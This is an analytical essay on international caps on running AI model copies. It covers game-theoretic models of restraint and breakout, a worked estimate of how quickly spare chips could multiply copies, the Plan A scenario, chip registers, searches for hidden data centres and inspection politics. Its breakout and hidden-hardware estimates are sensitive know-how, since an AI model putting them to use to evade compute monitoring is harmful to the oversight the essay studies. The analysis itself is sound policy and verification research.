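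When firms observe new capabilities only after a fixed lag, the temptation to race returns, and whether restraint survives depends on the risk of disaster. At low risk, restraint fails at any lag. At intermediate risk, it survives up to some maximum lag, and at high risk it survives any lag because racing is too dangerous even with a head start. A copying cap that depends on slow annual reports would therefore be unlikely to hold unless its members were already very afraid of disaster.

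### The price of watching each other

Monitoring costs money and misses some violations. Gan works out how much monitoring an agreement needs and how much its members would pay for. Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times per month it would expose a continuing violation, and let w be the response window in months. If exposures come at random, a violation goes unnoticed throughout the window with probability e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718.

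A country that breaks the agreement gets T if it escapes notice. If monitoring exposes it in time, its rival starts racing too and it gets R. Compliance is at least as good as this gamble if

C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R.

Taking logarithms turns this into m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] measures how tempting a breakout is. The deterrence floor, ξ/w, is the least monitoring that makes compliance worthwhile. Halving the response window, w, doubles the floor.

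Monitoring also has a ceiling, because each country pays η (eta) per unit, or ηm in total. A country that refuses the agreement gets R, so it will join only if C − ηm is at least R. The most monitoring it will accept is therefore (C − R)/η, the participation ceiling. An agreement can work only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling for both countries.

In Gan's example, the response window w is 12 months at the start of the pause and η is 27. ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so the floor is about 0.032 exposures a month. The ceiling is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring at the floor reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to about 1.64, still well above the 1.0 it would get from a race. If monitoring were twice as burdensome, the ceiling would drop below the floor and the countries would never sign. The floor rises during the pause because growing hardware shortens the response window.

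At the floor, a violation has only a 32% chance of timely detection. That is enough to deter a government that weighs the average result, because being caught would leave it much worse off. The figure is the same (T − C)/(T − R) as in the repeated game, since both calculations find the probability of ending up with R instead of T that is needed to deter a cheat. But a breakout attempted anyway has a 68% chance of success. Gan's governments never cheat when they expect to do worse on average, but a real one might misjudge the odds or be desperate.

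More monitoring would help, but in this example the countries would not pay for enough. Even with the most monitoring either country would accept, a breakout would succeed about 51% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 exposures a month, more than three times the rate at that limit. For a cap to prevent breakouts, rather than just make them a bad bet, monitoring would have to be much cheaper or the gains from restraint much larger.

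The conditions depend only on the payoffs, the response window and the price of monitoring, so they apply to copying caps too, whether the violation is forbidden research or a million extra copies. The numbers from the research case don't carry over, because starting copies of an existing model on chips an actor already owns could take much less time than catching up in research. That would shorten w and raise the floor. But a complier could respond just as quickly by starting copies of its own.

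Gan also assumes that every exposure is truthful and that a country either advances or doesn't. But under a copying cap, a small overrun could be an accounting error. And η covers only resources. If inspectors who count copies also learned military or commercial secrets, a government would count that as a further harm and accept less monitoring.

The threat to race must also be credible. In a game of chicken, a state that discovers a breakout prefers to stay restrained, so catching the defector achieves nothing. This problem arises in Gan when the payoffs use the catastrophe risks from the paper's own simulation, where an immediate race carries an 80% risk. During the first six months of the pause, the leader would not respond to a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. After that, enough safety research has accumulated to make racing a credible response. Extreme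 danger can therefore weaken an agreement that relies on the threat of a race.

### Why both sides might race anyway

Gan's conditions make a lasting cap possible but don't guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when they hold. A country that expects its rival to break the agreement gains nothing by keeping it. Likewise, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, racing in every round is an equilibrium however patient the players are.

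*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example at an intermediate level of risk, where racing and restraint are both equilibria. If its rival always races, a leading firm that slows down until the rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it raced throughout. That small loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh look at what might move firms from one equilibrium to the other. In their model, firms develop a dangerous technology until they stop for good, and each worries that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

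Better monitoring can make firms less willing to stop first. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, so both may wait. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and even faster detection can then restore it. A copying cap might avoid some of this waiting if it took effect on the same day for everyone, with inspections already running.

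### More actors, and rivals of unknown strength

When a cap has more than two members, each has its own T, C and R, and the cap is secure only if even the most tempted member has reason to keep it. Adding members also makes a violation more likely. If each member had an independent 5% chance of breaking the cap in a given year, the chance of at least one violation would be about 10% with two members and 40% with ten.

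*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. Exceeding a cap on copying is like cutting corners in that it gives an actor an advantage while putting everyone at risk, though the two are not the same.

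If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en. Here n is the number of teams and e now stands for enmity, from 0 to 1. When μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it worries less about the disaster it would cause by winning carelessly, while the advantage it gains by skimping on safety stays the same.

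Adding teams can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on what the teams know about one another. With a μ of 10 and maximum enmity, going from two teams to five raises the chance from about 10% to 22% if everyone knows everyone's capability, because a close rival is more likely. If each team knows only its own capability, the same change lowers the chance from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

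Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In most races, the states behave more safely if they know each other's capabilities, because a state that finds itself far behind has little reason to take risks. In highly decisive races, secrecy is safer, because states that learn they are almost level take more risks to get ahead. For one set of parameter values, secrecy becomes safer at the point where a lead of 0.1 (with capabilities ranging up to 1.44) gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

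Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of not knowing how far along a rival is. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. By 1961, when the United States discovered its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The American total passed 1,000 by 1965. The early space race showed that knowing can also be dangerous. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later.

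Declared copy counts could make an actor more or less likely to keep the cap. If a government wrongly believes that its rival is running ten million secret copies, an honest and verifiable count could stop that government from breaking the cap. But if two rivals are level and a small lead would be decisive, each could use accurate counts to work out how few extra copies it would need to get ahead.

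## How quickly a defector could break out using hardware it already has

To break out of a copying cap, a defector has to start extra copies and then run them until they produce a lead that nobody can undo. The cap is safe only if the other actors can detect the breakout, decide what to do and carry out their response before then. If starting the copies takes a day, building the lead takes six months and carrying out the response takes a month, the other actors have about five months to detect the breakout and decide what to do.

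Diplomats usually measure nuclear breakout time as the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran would raise this from two or three months to at least a year. Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to give up most of its enriched stock. A state with enough enriched uranium still has to build a weapon, so enrichment corresponds to the first part of a breakout from a copying cap. Enrichment is much slower than copying a file onto a chip because each centrifuge separates only a little material at a time.

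### A million chips, a tenth of them running copies

Suppose a company owns a million AI chips and each copy of its model needs eight of them. The cap allows 12,500 copies, which occupy 100,000 chips. The other 900,000 sit idle or do other work, such as training new models, and the company could switch them to running copies.

To multiply its copies tenfold, the company has to put the model's weights on another 112,500 groups of eight chips. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. A network link that carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, a modest speed for an AI data centre, can transfer them in 80 seconds. Each group that has the weights can send them to another, so the number of groups with the model can double every 80 seconds. Going from 12,500 copies to 125,000 takes four rounds, which last less than six minutes in total.

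The six-minute figure is calculated from assumed speeds. A real breakout would be slower, because engineers would have to stop other jobs, work around broken machines and give the new copies work. A few hours seems more realistic, but even that is very short compared with a year of enriching uranium.

If the company owns only the 100,000 chips that its permitted copies use, a tenfold increase would take more than three years at the recent pace of about one doubling a year. Even if the company found 900,000 chips for sale, it would need somewhere to run them. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data-centre construction, reports that a data centre can take more than four years to finish after the land is bought. Renting chips would be quicker, but more people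 would know about it.

After starting the copies, the defector still needs time to build a lead. If ten times the computing power makes research 3.2 times as fast, as it does with Gan's exponent of 0.5, the defector gains about 2.2 months on its rival every month. It would be a year ahead, measured at the old pace of research, after about five and a half months. Nearly all the time for detection and response therefore comes while the defector is building its lead, and better models or more chips could shorten that period considerably.

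### Gan's clock

A cap on copies does not stop members from buying chips, so rivals might see no violation while a member builds up spare hardware. If each member's stock of chips doubles every six months, a member that began with none to spare could run four times its permitted number of copies after one year and 16 times after two.

Gan works out what such accumulation does to a research pause between two countries. The leader is six months ahead when both stop. If the follower secretly resumes, it gains on the leader through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's ideas. Let G be the gap in capability, a the follower's own progress per month, and s the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after

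T = (1/s) × ln(1 + sG/a) months.

In the main example, closing the six-month gap takes 12 months. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it weakens as the follower has less left to learn from a leader that has stopped advancing. The follower has to close the rest of the gap through its own research, and the speed of that research depends on chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of research every year. The gap stays the same while both countries comply, but the follower closes it faster if it starts later.

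| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (exposures per month) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 neither would accept enough monitoring to deter a breakout. The most they will accept, about 0.056 exposures per month, deters a breakout only if the response window is at least 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement can no longer rely on voluntary cooperation.

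A fixed inspection standard could fail even earlier. Suppose inspectors promise to find any violation within a year. If a breakout starts at month 12 and they discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

The date is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations on Gan's example show.

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
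|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting research takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed progress to expert-surpassing AI takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

With monitoring at half the cost, the length of the pause sets the limit. Gan's pause ends at month 36, so a breakout that began after month 31.8 could not succeed before research restarted. Delays matter a great deal for a copying cap, because each month a complier needs to prepare its response shortens the agreement by about four months. A complier with spare chips could cut that delay to hours.

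Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as losing, which is a strong assumption. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader. But if the leader waits the full 36 months and then restarts, it still surpasses human scientists before the follower does, at month 39.6, because it has far more computing power. The clock therefore applies to contests in which a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because whoever holds it could use it to attack.

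### Rivals that are nearly equal

More evenly matched countries have less time. Suppose the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it. It catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, the countries would never sign. At half that cost, they could sign, at least at first, because the critical window would then be only about 3.4 months.

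If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a secret advance puts the defector ahead at once, and what matters is how big a lead it needs. Let L be the decisive lead, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause, and let d be the number of months since the pause began. The time needed to gain that lead is

12 × log₂(1 + (2^(L/12) − 1)/2^(d/12)) months.

The last division accounts for research speed doubling every year. A 12-month lead takes 12 months to build at the start, 7.0 months after a year of compliance and 3.9 months after two. Cooperation can then be sustained until month 12.4. If a nine-month lead is decisive, cooperation lasts only until month 5.7, and if a six-month lead is enough, cooperation can't start. Two leading AI companies, or two states with similar data centres, would probably be closer to this case than to Gan's main example.

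### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a much longer agreement. It is a scenario of what governments should do, not a prediction. The United States and China agree in 2029 to control AI development jointly, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Capability keeps rising under supervision until 2035, when the two countries pause for five years at the level of top human experts. Plan A does not cap copies, and millions or even billions of these expert-level AIs would be at work. It is still a useful test because it combines restraint with a huge and growing stock of chips.

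Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides audit, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's modellers gave around a 10% chance that a covert project would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then. If these estimates are right, the declared chips are a bigger danger than the hidden ones.

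A five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months. But Gan assumes computing power grows fourfold a year, while under Plan A it would grow only between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034. If growth is 1.6-fold a year and everything else in Gan's equations is unchanged, the follower's catch-up time stays above the critical window for all five years. At twofold growth, it drops below the window after about three and a half years.

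Plan A would also make the rivals more equal. It requires companies to publish their algorithms, and China's computing power would rise from a tenth of America's to more than half. If a 12-month lead is decisive, then with growth of 1.6-fold a year, cooperation between two equal countries would remain supportable for about two and a half years, half the length of the pause. That is probably an overestimate, because Gan starts counting when AI has just automated software engineering, while Plan A pauses at a stage where, in Gan's model, AI research is ten times as fast on the same chips.

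Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is more pessimistic about the second part of a breakout. Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With Gan's exponent, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040. A defector could also start using algorithms that everyone had studied but agreed not to run.

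Plan A relies on a very fast response. The blogger hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary* that China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would expect its rival to seize its data centres, and would destroy its own chips first. Davidson doubts that governments could detect a breach and act on it within a day or two, or that they would agree to lose so much of their economies. Plan A acknowledges the danger of building so many chips. In hardlyworking1's summary, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, concludes that building them makes sense only if rapid growth brings large benefits and both verification and the destruction of chips are reliable.

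### Buying more time

Capping chips instead of copies is the most direct way to lengthen the first part of a breakout. If the company with 12,500 permitted copies could own only the 100,000 chips those copies need, a tenfold breakout would take years instead of hours. Freezing the number of chips would also stop the accumulation of chips that drives Gan's clock. Forethought leans towards starting with such a freeze, by banning new data centres and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better software.

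The order matters, because governments can allow more chips later much more easily than they can persuade owners to destroy existing ones. But Davidson concedes that building capability through hardware is probably safer, since developers could use larger models whose reasoning people can read. Software improvements are also more likely to leak to secret projects. They let the same chips run more copies, so a chip cap slows growth in the number of copies but doesn't stop it completely.

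Locks could keep spare chips out of use without removing them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip to check whether a job follows agreed rules. A state couldn't change those rules without its partners' approval. To leave the agreement, it would have to manufacture unlocked chips or physically tamper with the locked ones, which would give its partners time to react. But a single software flaw might unlock huge numbers of chips at once. The defector could then start its copies within hours while its rivals' chips remained locked.

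With matched reserves, a defector could still begin a breakout quickly, but its rival could respond faster. For example, two companies might each keep 900,000 spare chips ready. If one secretly multiplies its copies tenfold and researches 3.2 times as fast for 30 days before its rival finds out, it gains a lead of about 65 days of progress at the old pace. The rival then starts its own extra copies and, at its new speed, can make that much progress in about three weeks. Without a reserve, the rival would have to buy chips while the defector kept pulling ahead.

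Unequal reserves can weaken the response. In Plan A, countries also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of their rivals' reach, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. The United States would hold 80% of this reserve and China 8%. Davidson points out that if both sides destroyed the rest, China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth. China would therefore have a strong reason not to carry out its threat.

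Gan finds two ways to gain time that don't involve spare chips. The first is to require both countries to do the same safety research while they comply, which makes cooperation safer and breaking the agreement less tempting. In one illustration, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, the critical window falls to 5.4 months, and cooperation can be supported until month 25.5. The second is to protect the leader's ideas better. Halving the rate at which they diffuse adds 2.9 months to the follower's initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3.

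### Why easy exit might make an agreement more stable

It may seem obvious that an agreement is safer if its members can't leave it quickly. But anything that slows a defector may also slow the members who need to answer it. Aarne and Petrie explore this with a simple model of two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Breaking it leads to a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability p. Winning the race safely is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the first state to break the agreement wins with probability f, keeping the agreement is better when

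W × (1 − p) × f < 1.

They suggest a p of 10% and a W of 1.5, which assumes that states care mostly about keeping what they already have. With these values, the agreement is stable if f is below 0.74.

Under an agreement that relies on inspection alone, everyone's chips can still run anything. A state that notices a breach can immediately put its own chips to the same forbidden use, so f should stay close to 0.5, and breaking the agreement is then worth only about 0.68. If the agreement relies on locks and one state finds a way round them, its rivals are still bound by the rules. If that raises f to 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.2, and the state has a reason to break it.

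A fast response will not deter a breach if winning is valuable enough. With a W of 2.5, breaking the agreement is worth more than 1 even when both sides have an equal chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie also warn that an agreement without locks could collapse suddenly, with both sides rushing to use large stocks of unrestricted chips. They suggest that the danger of such a race might discourage a breach, since a higher p makes breaking the agreement less attractive. This works only if governments recognise the danger.

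Their argument also assumes that the second state notices the breach while it can still catch up. A state that discovers a breakout after 30 days has a good chance of answering it if a decisive lead takes five and a half months to build. But if the lead takes two weeks, as in Davidson's calculation for 2033, the state has already lost by then, and being free to start extra copies doesn't help. Easy exit is therefore most likely to stabilise a copying cap in its early years, before members have enough chips to break out faster than others can detect it.

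## How outsiders could find and count the hardware

The chips that run AI are much easier for outsiders to find than the running copies, which leave no physical trace to count. In large numbers, the chips use as much electricity as a town, and they come from very few factories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three companies produce the fast memory these chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

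Outsiders can check a cap on chips by counting them, though the count doesn't show what the chips are doing. Rivals can also use the count to work out how much spare capacity an actor has for a breakout.

Inspectors could look for data centres instead of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise against relying on this because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no AI chips, and because developers are getting better at making distant sites work as one. The review is mainly about limits on training, but the problem of distant sites is even greater for a copying cap, since copies that work on separate tasks don't need to be in the same building.

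### Following a chip from factory to scrap

A chip register is a database that lists every AI chip with its owner and location. It starts at the factory, where the manufacturer declares each chip and its unique identifier. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could visit all of them to check their capacity and audit their stock. Sales records from the memory makers could provide a second count.

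Each time a chip is sold, the seller and buyer update the register. If their numbers don't match, someone has to explain why. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls, cites press reports about a cloud company in Singapore. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's list of equipment at the company's sites came to about 86,000. A register would have revealed this gap automatically, though the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

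A chip in use could confirm its location remotely. Several servers around the world would each send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The method gives only a rough location, and it depends on a secret key inside the chip that proves its identity.

Inspectors can also visit a site and look for a random sample of its listed chips. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing and inspectors look for n chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For example, if 1,000 of a site's 100,000 listed chips are missing, looking for 300 gives a 95% chance of discovering this. Between visits, cameras and jointly guarded gates would make it hard to move chips unnoticed.

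The register also has to account for chips that break or become obsolete. If the owner of a million chips could write off 3% without proof each year, 30,000 chips would drop out of the count annually. Inspectors would need to see the retired chips or watch the owner destroy them.

### What could start now

Scher and Thiergart wrote their review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. They estimated how long each measure would take to prepare.

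| Measure | Preparation time |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in data centres, with cameras inside | Under 1 year |
| Inspecting chip factories | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored gates and fences | Under 2 years |
| Documented custody along the supply chain | 1–3 years |
| Location checks by signal timing | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years |

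Estimates from November 2024 put the feasibility of documented custody at medium and that of the other measures at high, assuming that governments strongly want an agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, still makes the same distinction. In-person inspections could begin almost immediately, but remote location checks need better protection against tampering, because the security of current chips was not designed to withstand a well-resourced state.

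The hardest part may be the first declaration. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. A government that wanted to hide a reserve of chips would have its best opportunity before the register opened.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Cooling equipment makes large data centres recognisable in satellite images. In a test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, an image classifier found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed the four smaller ones. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would gather chips into monitored sites, also think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of about that size. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

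Electricity records can narrow the search. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Investigators could examine that many one by one. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use a lot of power around the clock, and a cheating state could refuse to share its utilities' records.

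Searches of public sources have missed most of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected data on more than 500 systems and estimated that these were 10% to 20% of those in existence. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a later search by Epoch AI identified sites containing 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. That search covered only the largest sites and used no secret intelligence, so a government should be able to find considerably more.

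People may reveal a site that satellites miss, since somebody has to build it, maintain it and use it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three use technology in or around the chips, and the others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The human methods need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. That depends largely on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

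Several weak methods can together form a useful deterrent. In Gan's example of a research pause, a 32% chance of exposure within a year was enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Three independent methods, each with a 15% chance of success, would have a 39% chance that at least one succeeds. Raising that to 90% would require each method to have about a 54% chance. These calculations probably overstate the combined chance, because a state that can evade one method may be good at evading the others too.

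### How much could stay hidden

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which is probably smaller because those chips are unlikely to have a single owner. They can't rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

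Smuggling gives some evidence of how many chips can go untracked. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Publicly alleged cases covered fewer than 300,000, so more than half of the estimate is smuggling that nobody had reported. A register with inspectors inside China would presumably have caught more of it.

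In Plan A, the AI Futures Project assumes a smaller share. It supposes that a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million.

A small share of the world's chips can be large compared with what a cap permits. Suppose two rivals use all their permitted chips for research, and one of them adds hidden chips. With Gan's exponent of 0.5, and no change in the rivals' models or hardware, the rival with hidden chips would gain a lead at the following rates.

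| Hidden chips as a share of permitted chips | Speed of research compared with the rival | Time to gain a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | About 20 years |
| 50% | 1.22 times | About 4½ years |
| 100% | 1.41 times | About 2½ years |
| 1,000% | 3.3 times | About 5 months |

If China had declared all its chips except the smuggled ones, its hidden chips would have equalled about half the declared total. With these, it would only slowly gain a lead over an equal rival if the cap let both use all their declared chips. But if each could use only a tenth of them, China's hidden chips would be five times the permitted number, and it would gain a one-year lead in about eight months.

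The table may also understate the danger, because a defector could use all its hidden chips for research while most permitted chips served customers. If 10% of the permitted chips did research, hidden chips equal to another 10% of the permitted total would double the defector's research capacity.

Freezing the world's stock of chips would slow a breakout that used declared hardware, but it would make hidden hardware matter more. If the registered stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a million hidden chips would go from being 5% of the total to less than 1% in two years. Under a freeze, they would stay at about 5% until they wore out.

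### Who would inspect

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear programmes and tries to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in time. In arms control, states check whether other states are keeping to agreed limits. A copying cap would probably need both. Inspectors would have to notice chips leaving a company's declared sites, and governments would have to judge whether a rival state was secretly helping.

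In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Under two-party treaties, states inspected each other in 95% of cases. Under treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to organise, and a state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

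One proposal is for a new international organisation for AI with three layers of inspection. A monitoring network would continuously collect information such as power use, chip exports and patterns in the use of cloud services. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and investigate anomalies or members' requests. Certain anomalies in computing power would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to make an accusation. Existing treaties let members demand such inspections, but nobody does so when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

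Automatic triggers would produce false alarms, and the proposal doesn't specify how sensitive they should be. If 1,000 sites each had a 1% chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors would make about 120 unnecessary visits a year. That seems manageable, since the IAEA carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year. But an alarm should lead only to a visit, not straight to retaliation.

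Recruitment could be a bigger problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also note that an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is much harder than testing for a nerve agent. Counting chips avoids that judgement, and much of the work would not require a top AI engineer.

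### What inspections give away

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but they would also have let inspectors spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

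In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a general explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state has to be open enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but that openness can reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. When any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would leave the other dangerously exposed, the two states can't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with limits.

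A chip register could show attackers which data centres to target. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about location or computing capacity could expose other strategic secrets. If that risk raised the cost of monitoring by about 75%, the countries in Gan's main example would never sign an agreement.

One reply is that inspections can be designed to reveal less. Checking a chip's location by signal timing shows only its general area. The UN board also describes meters that report a chip's energy use without revealing its calculations, and neutral data centres that rivals build and guard together. But the board reports that experts disagree widely about whether checks that would satisfy rival states can be built into the hardware. The most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

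Large data centres are also visible from space, so declaring one reveals less than declaring a hidden missile base would. Rivals have accepted very intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But Lamberth and Scharre find in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often when the weapon isn't especially valuable. States that expect AI to be decisive will probably guard it more closely than they guarded those missiles.

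Daley doubts that better technology will remove the conflict, because solving one problem can worsen another. More capable AI could find more violations in the same records, but it could also infer more secrets from them. If states respond by sharing less, each becomes less certain that the others are complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement can then demand more inspections.

Daley points out that the proposals for three and seven inspections reflected each government's political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, not a technical expert's calculation. Panda likewise finds that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. Members of a copying cap would have to decide how many hidden chips they could tolerate. A hundred thousand hidden chips would add only 1% to the capacity of a state allowed ten million, but would double the capacity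 of a company allowed 100,000.

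## How the number of running copies could be checked

Even if inspectors found every AI chip a company owns, they would not know how many copies of its model it was running, because the same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Chips that together produce 100 million tokens (word fragments) a second could be running 2 million copies at 50 tokens a second each, or 200,000 copies at 500.

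*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) splits the checking of AI computing into two tasks. Auditors have to rule out hidden computing power and confirm that the computing power they can see is used as its owner claims. A search for undeclared chips deals only with the first task.

### Why one fleet can run very different numbers of copies

A group of chips has to read the model's weights from memory to write one token. Reading them takes about as long for several dozen copies as for one, so operators normally batch many copies' requests and produce a token for each copy with each read. Larger batches raise total output but slow down each copy. Making every copy ten times as fast would therefore usually reduce total output, so 200,000 is probably an overestimate.

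Batching also makes it unclear what counts as a copy. One set of loaded weights may serve a hundred agents at once, each with its own task and working memory. If a cap counted sets of weights, its members could run many more agents within the limit by using bigger batches. But the number of agents working at the same time is what matters in a breakout. The earlier example of a company that needs eight chips for each copy did not include batching. With batches of 100, the same chips would run 100 times as many copies.

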